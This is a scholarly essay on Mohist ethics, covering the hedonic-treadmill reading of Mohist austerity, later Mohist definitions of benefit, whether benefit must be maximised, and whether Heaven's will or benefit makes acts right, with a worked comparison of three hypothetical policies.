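In *Austerity in Mohist Ethics*, Kim tries to show that the Mohists had a reason for austerity that would hold in good times too. On Kim's reading of Fraser, the Mohists took scarcity for granted, which may be why they kept their list of goods short, and that short list left no room between austerity and excess. Kim reverses this order and thinks they started from what psychologists now call the hedonic treadmill, the way people's standards adjust to whatever they have. A man is delighted with his first silk robe, but a year later silk is normal and he wants embroidery. If every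 luxury creates a desire for the next, no level of comfort above bare need is a principled place to stop. Since excess is wrong, people should stop at need, whether their state is rich or poor.

Kim finds similar thoughts in Greek and Roman writers. In the *Republic*, Plato warns that a city that goes beyond bare necessities will have limitless desires and will need wars to satisfy them. The Stoic Epictetus held that a person's body is the measure of what he should own. Someone who wants more from a shoe than a covering for his foot will want a gilded one, then a purple one, then an embroidered one.

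The evidence in the *Mozi* is thinner. In Book 6 the writer complains that some rulers make clothes for looks rather than for the body, which leaves their people dissolute and hard to govern. Fraser reads this as saying that interest in fine clothes makes people unruly. Kim reads it as a compressed version of Epictetus's remark about shoes. Kim also cites Mozi's refusal in Book 48 to relax even in a wealthy state, and the claim in Book 32 that people who enjoy music "surely" cannot do their jobs.

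Neither of the last two passages concerns growing desires. The Book 48 passage is about upkeep, and Mozi adds only that someone who waits for disorder before governing is like a man who starts digging a well when he is already choking. In Book 32 the farmer neglects his field because he is listening to music, not because he wants more and better music. Kim admits that he had to reconstruct more of the argument for the Mohists than for the Stoics.

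He could make more use of Book 7, where Mozi describes how the kings' music grew as each ruler added to what he had inherited. That is a kind of treadmill, though it ran for centuries. But Yao and Shun, whom Mozi ranks as the best rulers of all, also had music, and it did not stop them from governing well. Kim answers that Mozi counts such a small amount as none. A moderate opponent, though, is asking for a small amount of music that does no harm.

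Kim's argument also has problems that do not depend on the texts. It assumes that bare need is a firmer stopping point than comfort, but the carts the Mohists approved of are already a comfort. A man used to a cart may well want a faster one, and the Mohists did not conclude that the sage-kings should have built none. People can also set a limit where nature provides none. Nothing about the dead requires a coffin exactly three inches thick, yet the Mohists made that the rule for everyone. A ruler could likewise allow each village two festivals a year and refuse when some villagers asked for a third.

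Not all pleasures require more resources as desires grow. A woman who sings with her neighbours may want to sing better, but she can improve through practice, without using more grain. Fraser criticizes the Mohists for overlooking such pleasures of skill, among other goods. Kim mentions in a note that Kupperman, a modern writer on the treadmill, recommends focusing on skilled activities, and Kim grants that the Mohists have nothing similar.

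The treadmill argument is stronger against royal concerts than against music in general. A ruler who can tax and has nobody to restrain him may well want a larger orchestra every year, and his ministers would find a flat ban easier to defend than a request for moderation. But this gives no reason to think that music adds nothing to a farmer's life.

### Benefit as what pleases

Some later Mohists may have given up the short list of goods. The Canons, in Books 40 to 43, are brief statements, most with an Explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons* describes their ideas as distinct from those of the older essays, though clearly related to them. Canon A26 defines benefit as what one is pleased to get, and Canon A27 defines harm as what one dislikes getting. Neither mentions wealth, population or order. By the first definition, a seat at a concert would seem to be a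 benefit to a man who is pleased to get it.

In *Later Mohist ethics and philosophical progress in ancient China* (2021), Daniel Stephens argues that the later Mohists adopted a subjective criterion of benefit, so that what benefits people depends on what pleases them. This is a preference-satisfaction theory, in which a person's life is good to the extent that they get what they prefer. If Stephens is right, some Mohists answered the charge of narrowness, perhaps before Xunzi made it.

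According to Kim, Stephens concedes that the wording of the two definitions fits a list of goods as well as it fits preferences, and he argues mainly from the debates the later Mohists took part in. He thinks they had to come to terms with the fact that people value different things. He takes their Canons on price, which imply that prices depend on supply and demand, as one sign that they did.

A subjective criterion would also have given the later Mohists replies to their rivals. Writers in the *Zhuangzi* doubted that any standard of value holds for everybody. The later Mohists could have replied that everyone appeals to benefit, although different people are pleased to get different things. Mencius had accused the Mohists of denying their fathers. They could have replied that people prefer to care for their own families and to be cared for by them, so such care is itself a benefit. Stephens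 offers this as an alternative to A. C. Graham's view that the later Mohists defended their ethics by a priori reasoning, which does not depend on experience.

The argument from prices is weak. A Mohist could explain that pearls are expensive because many rich men want them and few are for sale, and still hold, as Mozi does in Book 46, that pearls do not enrich a state. The Mohists could also have answered Mencius without a theory of preference, since they already counted a son's devotion as part of order. The reply to the sceptics is better. A sceptic can reject any list of goods, but he can hardly deny that he is pleased to get some things, though he may still ask why anyone else should provide them.

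### Kim's objections

In *Are the later Mohists preference-satisfaction consequentialists?* (2023), Kim answers Stephens by arguing that the Canons rule out the subjective reading. Part of his evidence comes from Canon A19, where the later Mohists describe an ideal officer who does what he himself detests in order to bring about what is urgent for others. They use a word for "himself" there, so they could have said in A26 that benefit is what pleases the person himself, but they did not. They also describe what the officer does for others as urgent, not as pleasing.

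Kim finds a gap between desire and benefit in two more Canons. As he reads A75, a person who cannot tell whether something will help or harm him may follow his desires, but what he desires and what benefits him can differ. In A84 the later Mohists distinguish wanting a thing directly from wanting it after weighing its benefit. This distinction suggests that benefit comes first and that a sensible person adjusts his desires to it.

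A defender of Stephens can answer the point about weighing by saying that people weigh one preference against another, which requires no list of goods. A sick man does not want to swallow a bitter drug, but he weighs the taste against his wish to recover and decides that he wants it after all. The gap in A75 is harder to explain away, though some theories of preference allow for it by counting only what a person would want if he knew the facts.

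Canon A84 also creates a problem for Kim. The later Mohists speak there of detesting a thing after weighing its harm, but in A27 they define harm by what one detests. He therefore proposes that the word for "detest" has two senses. In A27 it describes the thing as detestable, and in A84 it describes the person's attitude. This is possible, but a reader who did not already favour a list of goods would have little reason to give the word two senses.

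Kim also objects that Stephens makes the later Mohists concede an implausible amount. The earlier Mohists blamed turmoil on people's differing standards, and Kim sees no clear sign that their successors came to welcome the differences. He argues that people who feared the treadmill would not have made desire the measure of benefit. *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts* adds that even if A26 does refer to what pleases each individual, the Mohists would have allowed only pleasure in the basic goods.

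This last argument is only as strong as the evidence for the treadmill. Kim gets somewhat better support from the date of Book 6, which is probably at least as late as the Canons. If so, some Mohists were still complaining about ornamental clothes after others had defined benefit as what one is pleased to get. But the Mohists were divided into sects, and one sect's austerity is weak evidence that another was austere.

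### What the wording can decide

The definitions in A26 and A27 have no grammatical subject. Kim notes that they could refer to what pleases each person, what pleases every person, what pleases people in general, or what is objectively pleasing. If A26 is about what pleases each person, a pearl benefits the man who buys it, because it pleases him. If it is about what pleases every person or people in general, the obvious candidates for benefit are food, warmth and safety, and the later Mohists have only found a short description for the old goods.

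Kim also points out that the definitions do not settle whether being pleased to get a thing makes it a benefit or is merely evidence that it is one. Suppose a man is pleased to get a jar of wine that he does not know is poisoned. The wine benefits him if being pleased makes it a benefit, but if being pleased is only evidence, the evidence here is misleading.

The wording does not perfectly fit a theory of preference either, because a person prefers a thing before getting it and is pleased afterwards. A boy who begs for a flute may be disappointed the moment he holds it, so by A26 the flute is not a benefit to him, even though he preferred it. A woman who never wanted a cat may be delighted by the stray that moves into her house, so the cat is a benefit to her. This brings the definition closer to hedonism, though being pleased to get a thing is not the same as enjoying it. The sick man is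 pleased to get his bitter drug but does not enjoy taking it.

The later Mohists defined benefit by someone's reaction to it, which the core chapters never do. This definition fits a large population badly, since hardly anyone except a ruler is pleased to get one. But a short definition need not replace the list of goods. A person can define food as what nourishes and still think that only a few hundred plants are worth growing. A definition that an opponent will accept before the two sides argue about cases is also useful in a debate.

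A terse fragment of the *Greater Choosing*, in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 11*, seems to say that a father who thinks music benefits his son, and desires it for him, loves his son, but that a father who thinks this and seeks music for his son does not benefit him. If benefit were whatever pleases the son, whether the father benefited him would depend on whether the boy liked music, which the writer does not consider. The writer appears to assume, like the Mohists of Book 32, that music is no benefit.

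A defender of Stephens could reply that the fragment is only about mistaken beliefs, because just before it the writer discusses someone who mistakes a man called Zang for his own parent. Perhaps this son dislikes music. But the writer chose music as the example of something a loving father wrongly believes to be good for his child, and a Mohist who had come to count whatever pleases people would more likely have chosen something else. The character for music could also mean pleasure, though that reading would hardly help Stephens.

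## Whether benefit must be maximised

A ruler also needs to know how much benefit he must produce, whether benefit consists of the three goods or of whatever pleases people. Suppose he spends a winter's labour on a road that saves his farmers an hour's walk each day, when the same labour could have drained a marsh and fed two hundred more families. The road benefits people, so he has done right if the Mohists required only some benefit, but wrong if they required the greatest possible benefit.

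Most interpreters have taken Mozi to require the greatest possible benefit. Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi call this view an orthodoxy and trace it to Joseph Edkins, who in 1859 described Mozi as a utilitarian and an ally of Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism. They also find it in a 1992 article by Dirk Vorenkamp, who describes Mozi as weighing pros and cons to bring about the greatest benefit.

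### The evidence for maximising

The Mohists thought that wrongs differ in degree. In Book 17 they say that the more a man injures others, the graver his crime. In the Chinese Text Project's translation, murdering ten people is ten times as unrighteous as murdering one and calls for ten death penalties, and murdering a hundred is a hundred times as unrighteous. A person can be executed only once, so the number of penalties must be a measure of how grave the crime is. Each victim adds the same amount to that total, which is how a utilitarian adds up suffering.

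But the Mohists grade only harmful acts here, and they forbid all of them. They do not rank good acts or say that a ruler who feeds nine hundred families does wrong if he could have fed a thousand. Similarly, a modern court gives a longer sentence for stealing a car than for stealing a bicycle, without holding that citizens must give away as much as they can.

In Book 18 of the Chinese Text Project's translation, Mozi weighs a conqueror's gains against his losses, so benefit is a net amount. But a policy that loses more than it gains is wrong whether or not benefit must be maximised, so this calculation does not show whether the Mohists thought it must be. Book 19 is better evidence, because there the Mohists compare war with a better policy, which is to win a name for righteousness by helping small states.

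The Mohists' formula about promoting the benefit of the world and eliminating harm weakly supports the same conclusion. *Mohism and Maximizing* suggests that both verbs imply maximising. This is plausible for "eliminate", because halving a harm does not eliminate it. It is less plausible for "promote", because a doctor can promote her patients' health without making each of them as healthy as possible.

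Book 25 models the benevolent person on a dutiful son who holds back no strength, knowledge or means. The son sets out to enrich his parents only if they are poor, which suggests that he must do all he can to relieve their poverty but need not keep enriching them once it is relieved.

The clearest support for maximising is in the *Greater Choosing*. Fraser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons*, translates the later Mohists' rule as "among benefits, select the greatest; among harms, select the smallest". They illustrate it with a traveller whom robbers force to give up a finger, an arm or his life. Kim translates another remark as saying that if the benefit to the world is alike, "there is no choosing". This implies that a difference in benefit would be a reason to choose, whereas someone who accepted any beneficial option would have no reason to choose a large benefit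 over a small one.

This evidence is limited because the rule is late, and Fraser finds no discussion in the core chapters of how to add up or maximise benefit. He also thinks the rule was meant for special cases, where ordinary standards conflict or every option looks bad. Similarly, a hospital may tell its doctors to treat patients in whatever order saves the most lives after an earthquake, without expecting them to spend all their free time saving as many lives as possible.

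### Enough or the most

In *Austerity in Mohist Ethics*, Kim argues that the Mohists had no maximising principle because their list of goods was short. He uses Loy's distinction between three meanings of "benefiting" others: not harming them, helping them meet their basic needs, or benefiting them in any way, such as by giving them an iPod. Kim thinks the Mohists asked for more than not harming. If they meant any benefit at all, there would be no stable line between enough and the most, because he thinks desires grow with every luxury. Basic needs, however, have a natural limit. By the Mohists' standard, a family with enough grain for the year and a warm coat for everyone gains nothing from a second coat each.

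This explains the instruction to craftsmen in Book 21 to stop when people have enough. But the Mohists set no such limit on population, and twice as many people with enough to eat is twice as much benefit, at least if population counts as good in itself. *Mohism and Maximizing* similarly argues that only order, of the three goods, seems to have an upper limit.

A goal of "enough" also gives little guidance when there is not enough. The same contributor imagines two people who both want a hundred grapes. One needs exactly a hundred to get into a show, so ninety are no more use to him than eighty. The other wants as many as possible up to a hundred, so he prefers ninety. The Mohists must be like the second person. If a ruler could save either ninety or eighty of a hundred starving families, they would hardly have told him that the choice made no difference because some would starve either way.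 Below the limit they would choose as maximisers do, and most of the states they advised were below it. Kim's reading and the usual one differ only for a state whose people all have enough.

### What benefits and what benefits most

Manyul Im began the discussion in *Mohism and Maximizing* by asking whether a theory can rest entirely on benefit without requiring the most benefit. He compares two principles, "choose what benefits" and "choose what benefits most". Under the first, a ruler must avoid harmful options but may take any beneficial one, so the road and the marsh would both be acceptable.

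Bill, the contributor who gave the grapes example, tests the first principle with two men. Smith has ten options of increasing value, and the fifth is to stand still. Jones is in the same situation, but pegs in his joints leave him only the ninth and tenth. Smith may choose the ninth, since it is much better than standing still. If Jones may choose it too, he is free to take the worst option he has. If he may not, the same act with the same results is right for Smith and wrong for Jones. The problem arises because "beneficial" means better than some alternative, and Jones cannot stand still, which is the alternative used to judge Smith's choice.

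One solution is to compare everyone's options with the way things are now. The Mohists seem to do this when they ask whether lavish funerals can enrich the poor or increase a small population. Jones may then choose the ninth option if it improves on the present. But in a famine every available policy may leave people worse off than they are now, and "choose what benefits" would then rule out all of them. The later Mohists dealt with this by holding that choosing the smallest harm counts as choosing benefit. In such cases they were comparing the available options with one another, as a maximiser does, rather than with the present.

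The two principles always agree when there are only two options and one is to leave things as they are. Most Mohist arguments concern choices of this kind, such as whether to go to war or disband an orchestra. These arguments work equally well on either principle, so we cannot tell from them which one the Mohists held.

Inclusive care is an exception, because the Mohists did not consider a third option, milder favouritism towards one's own family. Their argument therefore shows, as Fraser says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that inclusive care is permissible but not that it is obligatory. To show that it was the best policy, they most needed to compare it with this milder favouritism. If they wanted only a good policy, they had no reason to insist that everyone adopt inclusive care.

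Im also suggests that people in early China may have thought of things as simply beneficial or harmful, without degrees of either. Bill replies that benefiting many people would then be no better than benefiting a few. He is right that this view is too strange to attribute to the Mohists without direct evidence, and the multiplication in Book 17 and the talk of doubling in Book 20 count against it. Im's other suggestion, that nobody had yet asked whether benefit must be maximised, is much more plausible for the core chapters.

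Another contributor proposes a middle view, on which doing some good is required, doing more earns extra credit, and more is expected of those with more power. This fits the way the Mohists praise the sage-kings without blaming farmers for falling short of them. It is less helpful to a ruler, who still needs to know when he has done what is required.

### Three policies and three goods

A ruler who wants to choose the best policy also has to compare wealth, population and order with one another. Suppose he disbands his orchestra, freeing five hundred workers. They could dig canals, clear empty land for young families to settle, or patrol the roads. The table compares each option's results over ten years with those of keeping the orchestra. It uses robberies as a stand-in for order, though order is much more than the absence of robbery.

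| Policy | Grain stored each year | People after ten years | Robberies each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 6,000 bushels more | 200 more | 10 fewer |
| Settlement | 1,000 bushels less | 900 more | 20 fewer |
| Patrols | 3,000 bushels more | 100 more | 60 fewer |

The settlement uses up grain because the settlers eat from the granaries while they clear the land. The patrols make farmers feel safe enough to work more distant fields, which adds grain.

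One policy dominates another if it is better on every good. Canals and patrols both dominate keeping the orchestra. If digging the canals during the spring sowing produced less grain, fewer people and more robberies than digging them in winter, the winter canals would dominate the spring ones. We can reach these conclusions without deciding how much grain a person is worth. But none of the three policies in the table dominates another, because canals bring the most grain, settlement the most people and patrols the most order. Settlement does not even dominate keeping the orchestra, because it leaves less grain.

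Ranking the policies by the number of goods on which each is better does not help either, because the ranking is circular. Canals beat patrols on grain and people, patrols beat settlement on grain and order, and settlement beats canals on people and order.

To rank the three policies, the ruler needs weights. Suppose he counts each extra person as equal to 5 bushels a year and each robbery prevented as equal to 20. Canals then score 6,000 + (200 × 5) + (10 × 20) = 7,200, patrols 4,700 and settlement 3,900. If he raises the weight of a person to 20 bushels, settlement scores highest with 17,400, against 10,200 for canals and 6,200 for patrols. If he keeps a person at 5 but counts a robbery as 100, patrols score highest with 9,500, against 8,000 for canals and 5,500 for settlement. Fixed weights are a simplification, since a thousand bushels matter far more in a famine than after a good harvest.

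The rule "choose what benefits" has the same problem. If an extra person and a prevented robbery each count as one bushel, the settlement gains 920 and loses 1,000, so it is a harm. If each counts as two, it is a benefit. Bill points out in *Mohism and Maximizing* that if the goods could not be compared, a policy that greatly increased one and slightly reduced another could never count as beneficial, unless every policy that increased one good and reduced another did too.

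The Mohists do not assign weights to wealth, population and order, but in their argument about empty towns in Book 18 they compare lives with land in a way that implies a good matters more when it is scarce. Mozi's advice to choose doctrines according to a state's troubles suggests the same principle. A hungry state would then dig canals, a thinly populated one would settle land, and a lawless one would patrol its roads. However, the Mohists never state this as a rule, and it does not settle what a state that is both hungry and lawless should do first. Fraser thinks they did not expect their standard to settle every case without practical wisdom.

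The Mohists could condemn lavish funerals and aggressive war without weighing wealth, population and order against one another, because they describe both practices as making a state poorer, less populous and more disorderly.

### Whether benefit is the only duty

The usual reading combines two claims, that people should produce as much benefit as possible and that they have no other duty. Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi dispute the second. They accept that the Mohists gave great weight to the benefit of the world, but argue that other considerations limit how people may pursue it.

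Defenders of the usual reading often cite Canon A8, which says that righteousness is benefit. Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi answer that the Mohists also call it unrighteous to benefit oneself by harming others, so some benefits are not righteous. If an interpreter replies that only good forms of benefit count, they argue, then something other than benefit must make those forms good. This objection is weak because, although a thief who robs an orchard does benefit, the Mohists' standard is the benefit of the world, which includes the orchard's owner. To count the owner's loss, an interpreter needs only a wider view of whose benefit matters, not a second value.

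Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi next cite Book 17, where the Mohists say that killing one person is unrighteous and incurs one death penalty. The Mohists reach this verdict without asking what the killing achieved, so Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi read it as a blanket prohibition that no amount of benefit could override. But the killer in Book 17 wants his victim's clothes and sword. The Mohists do not consider a killing that would save anyone, so they do not say whether its results could justify it. They also approved of executions and of the sage-kings' punitive wars, so the prohibition can cover only wrongful killing.

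Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi also reinterpret the rule about taking the smaller harm. On their reading, the traveller who gives up a finger makes a choice that is tolerable, given the alternatives, but not right. A maximiser would have to call it right. They admit that the two views would recommend the same choice and differ only in their reasons. They follow Ian Johnston's translation, in which such weighing is not about right and wrong. Kim prefers Fraser's, in which an act that is normally wrong can turn out right after weighing. Johnston's version would imply that weighing for oneself is not about right and wrong while "seeking" on behalf of the world is, which is hard to accept because the text describes seeking as a kind of weighing. The best evidence for Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reading is a fragment about killing one person to preserve the world, but translators disagree about it.

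Their alternative is to treat Mohism as "simply Mohism", with no Western label. They think such labels hide what is distinctive in it and get the Mohists blamed for other people's mistakes. This is a fair warning, but a Mohist who recognises limits on the pursuit of benefit still has to say what they are, and whether a ruler who stays within them must do the most good he can or only some. The position also has closer Western parallels than they suggest, since many modern philosophers believe in a duty to do good that other duties limit.

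### Acts, rules and ways of life

All these readings leave open what a Mohist should judge by its benefits. Suppose a magistrate catches a first-time thief who will certainly never steal again, and whose children will go hungry without him. The magistrate should probably let the man go if he judges the single act by its results, but punish him like anyone else if he asks which rule would have the best results when everyone follows it. He might also ask which whole way of running a society is best, including how it trains its magistrates and whether people trust them. It would then matter that a magistrate who bends the law whenever he thinks it useful may soon bend it to favour his family.

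Fraser thinks the Mohists judged whole ways (*dao* in Chinese), either of living or of doing some particular thing. A *dao* covers customs and institutions together with the attitudes, skills and virtues that belong to them. Fraser sees a resemblance to rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their results, but he prefers the name "*dao* consequentialism". He also notes that the Mohists compared new cases with models, whereas a rule utilitarian applies general principles.

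The core chapters support him, since they nearly always discuss general practices such as funerals, music and war. His reading also explains the Mohists' flat condemnation of murder in Book 17 better than Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi do. A society where nobody considers murdering people for profit is safer than one where each person weighs the gains and losses, so the Mohists could forbid murder outright and still base the prohibition on benefit.

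The evidence for judging single acts is the ranking of crimes in Book 17 and the later rule about weighing. Fraser grants that weighing amounts to act consequentialism, the view that each act is right or wrong according to its own results. But he treats it as a procedure for emergencies and conflicts within a larger theory. In ordinary life, the later Mohists' code tells people to do more for parents, elders and rulers than for others. Fraser thinks they based this code on its benefits to everyone, but he admits that the damaged texts do not rule out a mixed theory in which some duties rest on something else. Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi hold a view close to this mixed theory.

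If the Mohists judged ways of life, the demand on individuals is much lighter. A farmer who ploughs, looks after his parents and helps his neighbours has done what the way requires, and he need not keep asking whether he could do more good elsewhere. A ruler cannot avoid the question as easily, because he decides which way his people will follow. Fraser sometimes writes as if the way must be the best one for society, and sometimes as if any beneficial practice is permissible. The Mohists do not settle the point, even where they give measurements. They compare a three-inch-thick coffin with several nested coffins, but they never ask whether a two-inch coffin would do as well and save wood.

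## Whether benefit or Heaven's will makes an act right

A ruler may accept that he should benefit the world and still ask why benefit should determine what is right. The Mohists come closest to an answer in Books 26 to 28, their three essays on Heaven's intent, where they argue that Heaven wants people to benefit one another. Interpreters disagree about whether benefiting people is right because Heaven wants it, or Heaven wants it because it is right.

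### What Heaven wants

Book 26 of the *Mozi*, titled *Will of Heaven I* in the Chinese Text Project, opens with a warning about offending Heaven. A man who offends the head of his family can hide with the neighbours, and one who offends his lord can flee to another state, yet in both cases his relatives urge him to be careful. Nobody can flee from Heaven, which sees into woods and valleys where no one lives, but people never warn one another about offending it.

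The Mohists' plainest reason for obeying Heaven is fear. They say Heaven put the sage-kings on the throne because they loved and benefited the people, and cut short the lives of the tyrants who oppressed them. They also appeal to gratitude. Heaven made the sun, moon and stars to guide people, and it sends snow, frost, rain and dew so that grain and flax will grow. In Book 27 the Mohists compare people who give nothing in return to a son who grows up and neglects the father who worked hard for him. Finally, they think Heaven is the noblest and wisest being. As evidence, Mozi says that an emperor who falls ill fasts, bathes and sacrifices to Heaven, but that he has never heard of Heaven praying to an emperor.

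Book 27 also lists what Heaven wants. People should use their strength to help one another, teach what they know and share their wealth. Rulers should govern diligently and subjects should work hard. The state will then be orderly and rich, its people warm and well fed, and it will have jade and pearls to give to its neighbours.

The Mohists infer all this from Heaven's conduct, and some of the inferences are poor. In Book 28 they argue that the lord of Chu shows that he loves the people of Chu by accepting their offerings, so Heaven, which accepts offerings from every country, must love everyone. But they complain elsewhere about lords who take their people's grain to pay for bells, so they knew that a lord can accept offerings without loving the givers.

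The argument from nature is little better, since droughts and floods come from the sky too. The Mohists treat these as punishments, and say that Heaven sends disease and untimely frost when an emperor judges lawsuits badly. On this view, good weather is a sign that Heaven cares and bad weather is a sign that it punishes, so no weather could count against the theory. The frost also ruins the crops of farmers who had no part in the emperor's judgements.

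### Two orders of explanation

Dennis Ahern started the modern debate in 1976 by pointing out that the Mohists have two tests of a right act. An act is right if and only if it benefits the world, and also if and only if it accords with Heaven's will. Hemmingsen explains in *The Tension Between Divine Command Theory and Utilitarianism* that both tests could be correct. They conflict only if each is supposed to say what *makes* the act right. A patient has a fever if and only if a good thermometer gives a high reading, but the reading does not cause the fever.

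Hemmingsen reports that Ahern concluded Mozi was inconsistent. According to Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi, Ahern more cautiously held that the texts do not show whether benefit or Heaven's will is the more basic test, so Mozi could have been either a utilitarian or a religious authoritarian.

David Soles argued in 1999 that Heaven's will is more basic than benefit. This makes Mozi a divine command theorist, someone who holds that acts are right because a god wills them. In Soles's view, benefit is only a convenient sign of what Heaven wants, because Heaven happens to want the world to benefit. Wealth, population and order would then matter because Heaven wants them.

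The two possible orders of explanation are these:

- Heaven wants people to benefit one another, and that is why it is right to do so.
- It is right for people to benefit one another, and that is why Heaven wants them to.

Socrates raises the same question about the Greek gods in Plato's *Euthyphro*. The difference would matter in practice only if Heaven willed something harmful. Suppose Heaven ordered every state to burn a tenth of its harvest each autumn, and no good came of it. If Soles is right, people ought to burn the grain. He accepts this, though he thinks Heaven never gives such an order. If benefit makes acts right, burning the grain would be wrong, and Heaven's will would no longer be a good guide.

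Dirck Vorenkamp argued in 1992 that Mozi was a rule utilitarian with a single rule, always to obey Heaven, which Mozi justified by its good results. On this reading, people should obey an order to burn the grain if Heaven's other orders do far more good than this one does harm. If most of Heaven's orders were harmful, people would have no reason to keep the rule.

### Heaven as an expert

In 2001 Kristopher Duda defended the utilitarian reading by comparing Heaven to an expert in mathematics. Someone stuck on a hard problem may ask the expert, whose answer will be right, but not because the expert gave it. Heaven is likewise the expert on how people should act. Since it always wants what benefits the world, people can use its will to test their conduct, but the benefit is what makes the conduct right.

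Fraser takes a similar view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He points out that the Mohists never define righteousness as what Heaven intends. They call Heaven's intent a standard, like the wheelwright's compass, and a wheel is round because of its shape, not because it fits the compass. He adds that they give moral reasons for trusting Heaven, such as its impartiality and benevolence. They would not need these reasons if an act were right simply because Heaven willed it.

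### The passages that bear on the question

The main text for the divine command reading is the opening of Book 27, where Mozi asks where righteousness comes from. He argues that righteousness is good government, because the world is orderly with it and disorderly without it. (Mei's translation has "the standard" where the Chinese has "good government".) Since the ignorant and lowly cannot govern the noble and wise, he reasons, righteousness must come from the noble and wise. He concludes that it comes from Heaven, which is the noblest and wisest of all.

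Fraser thinks this doesn't have to mean more than that a righteous society exists when people follow Heaven's example. The argument supports him, because it concerns who governs whom. An office's good order may come from a good manager, but she does not decide what counts as good order.

The Mohists insist that Heaven is both noble and wise, but the two qualities support different answers. If Heaven made acts right by willing them, it would need authority but not wisdom, just as the inventor of a game need not be wise to set its rules. An expert on what is right would need wisdom but not rank.

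An argument in Book 26 is better evidence against Soles. The Mohists ask how they know that Heaven wants righteousness. They answer that righteousness brings the world life, wealth and order, and that Heaven wants the world to have all three. If "righteous" meant "what Heaven wants", they would not have needed an argument. Soles could reply that he is explaining what makes acts right, not what the word means. But in this argument Heaven still wants righteousness for its results. The argument does not explain why life, wealth and order are good, so Soles can still say that they are good because Heaven wants them.

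The search for a standard in Book 4 also counts heavily against Soles, although the text is late. The Mohists reject human models there because those models lack benevolence, so they must have had an idea of benevolence before they settled on Heaven. But the same book contains an instruction that fits his view, "What Heaven desires, do it; what Heaven does not desire, stop." It has the same form as the test in Book 32, with Heaven's desire in place of benefit to the people.

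Soles's best evidence outside the essays on Heaven may be the sage-kings' punitive wars, which the Mohists justify by Heaven's orders rather than by results. But the targets were tyrants who harmed their people, so a Mohist who cared only about benefit could have approved of the same wars.

Daniel Johnson (2011), in *Mozi's Moral Theory*, agrees that the texts support either reading on the surface, but concludes that the divine-will reading is stronger. This is hard to reconcile with Books 4 and 26, where the Mohists judge Heaven by its benevolence and explain its wishes by their results. The evidence favours Duda and Fraser, but not decisively. Settling the question would require a passage in which a Mohist considers whether to obey a harmful order from Heaven, and the three essays on Heaven contain none.

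### The charge of circularity

Fraser admits that, on his reading, the Mohists may be arguing in a circle. They defend benefit as the right standard by appealing to Heaven's intent, and they defend Heaven's intent as reliable by saying that Heaven is benevolent and impartial, meaning that it benefits everyone. Someone who doubted that everyone's benefit matters would have no reason to admire such a Heaven. Fraser therefore suggests that the appeal to Heaven illustrates Mohist ethics more than justifies it.

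The Mohists could avoid the circle by relying on Heaven's wisdom alone. A patient can trust a doctor because of her record, without knowing what is wrong with him. Likewise, if the Mohists first showed that Heaven is wise and then found that it wants people to benefit one another, they would have learned something about right and wrong. But their main evidence of Heaven's wisdom is that it rewards and punishes emperors and can take away disease, which shows only that it is powerful.

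Soles's reading avoids this circle, because Heaven would need no moral qualifications to make acts right. But he has to explain why anyone ought to obey Heaven. Fear doesn't explain this, since it would equally be a reason to obey a bandit. Gratitude is a better reason, but then the duty to repay a benefactor would be more basic than Heaven's will. According to Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi, Ahern suggested that a principle of gratitude might be more fundamental than either of the two tests.

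A circular appeal to Heaven can still be useful. A lord planning a raid can ask what a wise and kind ruler of both states would think of it. If he already has some concern for his neighbours, the question may remind him of losses he has overlooked, but it will not persuade a lord who has no concern for them.

Fraser thinks the Mohists sometimes confuse judging impartially with living impartially. They tell people to act as Heaven does. But Heaven can send rain on every field, while a farmer can plough only a few, so an impartial judge would probably tell each farmer to plough his own.

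### Whether the Mohists needed to choose

Xiufen Lu argued in 2006 that the whole debate rests on a misunderstanding of the Chinese idea of Heaven. She holds that Heaven is not a person, so it cannot be separated from what it wills, and its will could not conflict with the world's benefit. Hemmingsen is inclined to agree, while Johnson rejects Lu's claim that the debate is misguided.

Lu's description fits the three essays badly, because in them Heaven loves people, accepts their offerings and even announces its verdict on the sage-kings. Even if benefit and Heaven's will could never conflict, it would still matter which one explains the other. If a mathematician never made mistakes, her answers would still not be right because she gave them.

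Hemmingsen tries to explain why the Mohists left the question open by comparing them with George Berkeley, an eighteenth-century Irish philosopher and clergyman. Berkeley thought it self-evident that creatures must obey their creator, which sounds like a divine command theory. But he also thought that God wants humans to flourish, and that the right moral rules are those that best promote their welfare. His interpreters, like Mozi's, therefore have to choose whether divine will or human welfare makes an act right.

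Berkeley held that trees and rocks are ideas, which continue to exist when no human perceives them because God still does. He could therefore treat the regularities of nature as a language in which God makes his intentions known. The Mohists took the world to be as the senses present it. Hemmingsen argues that neither Berkeley nor the Mohists believed in a hidden reality behind nature or saw a need to look for an essence of morality, so they could learn from nature how to live without asking what makes an act right.

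This fits the Mohists' practical way of thinking, but it is incomplete. Mozi says at the opening of Book 27 that anyone who wants to be righteous must examine where righteousness comes from. He was evidently interested in the source of morality, though he was looking for someone who knows and enforces it, not for a definition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* suggests that benefit and Heaven's will may answer different questions. People would use benefit to identify which ways of acting are right, and Heaven's will would explain why they are obliged to act in those ways. Similarly, a man can look up how much tax he owes in a table, but he owes it because a parliament passed the law. The weakness of the proposal is that if Heaven's will is the source of the obligation, a change in what Heaven willed would change what people ought to do, just as the man would owe a different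 amount if parliament changed the table. Soles holds that what people ought to do would change in this way.

The encyclopedia also notes that the Mohists hardly ever appeal to Heaven's will when they argue for their other proposals. They test those proposals by benefit, as Soles would expect. On Duda's view this is a little odd, since people normally consult an expert if they have one. But people don't need an expert when benefit and harm are easy to judge, and the Mohists thought the harm done by lavish funerals was obvious once they had described it.

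### Whom Heaven benefits

In 2024 Kim proposed that benefit to the world and Heaven's intent pick out the same acts but emphasize different things. When the Mohists speak of benefit, they consider an act's results, but when they speak of Heaven's intent, they also consider what people have done, because Heaven rewards and punishes past conduct. Kim concludes that people should learn from Heaven's reactions whom to benefit, and that the "world" in the Mohists' formula excludes those who have done serious wrong.

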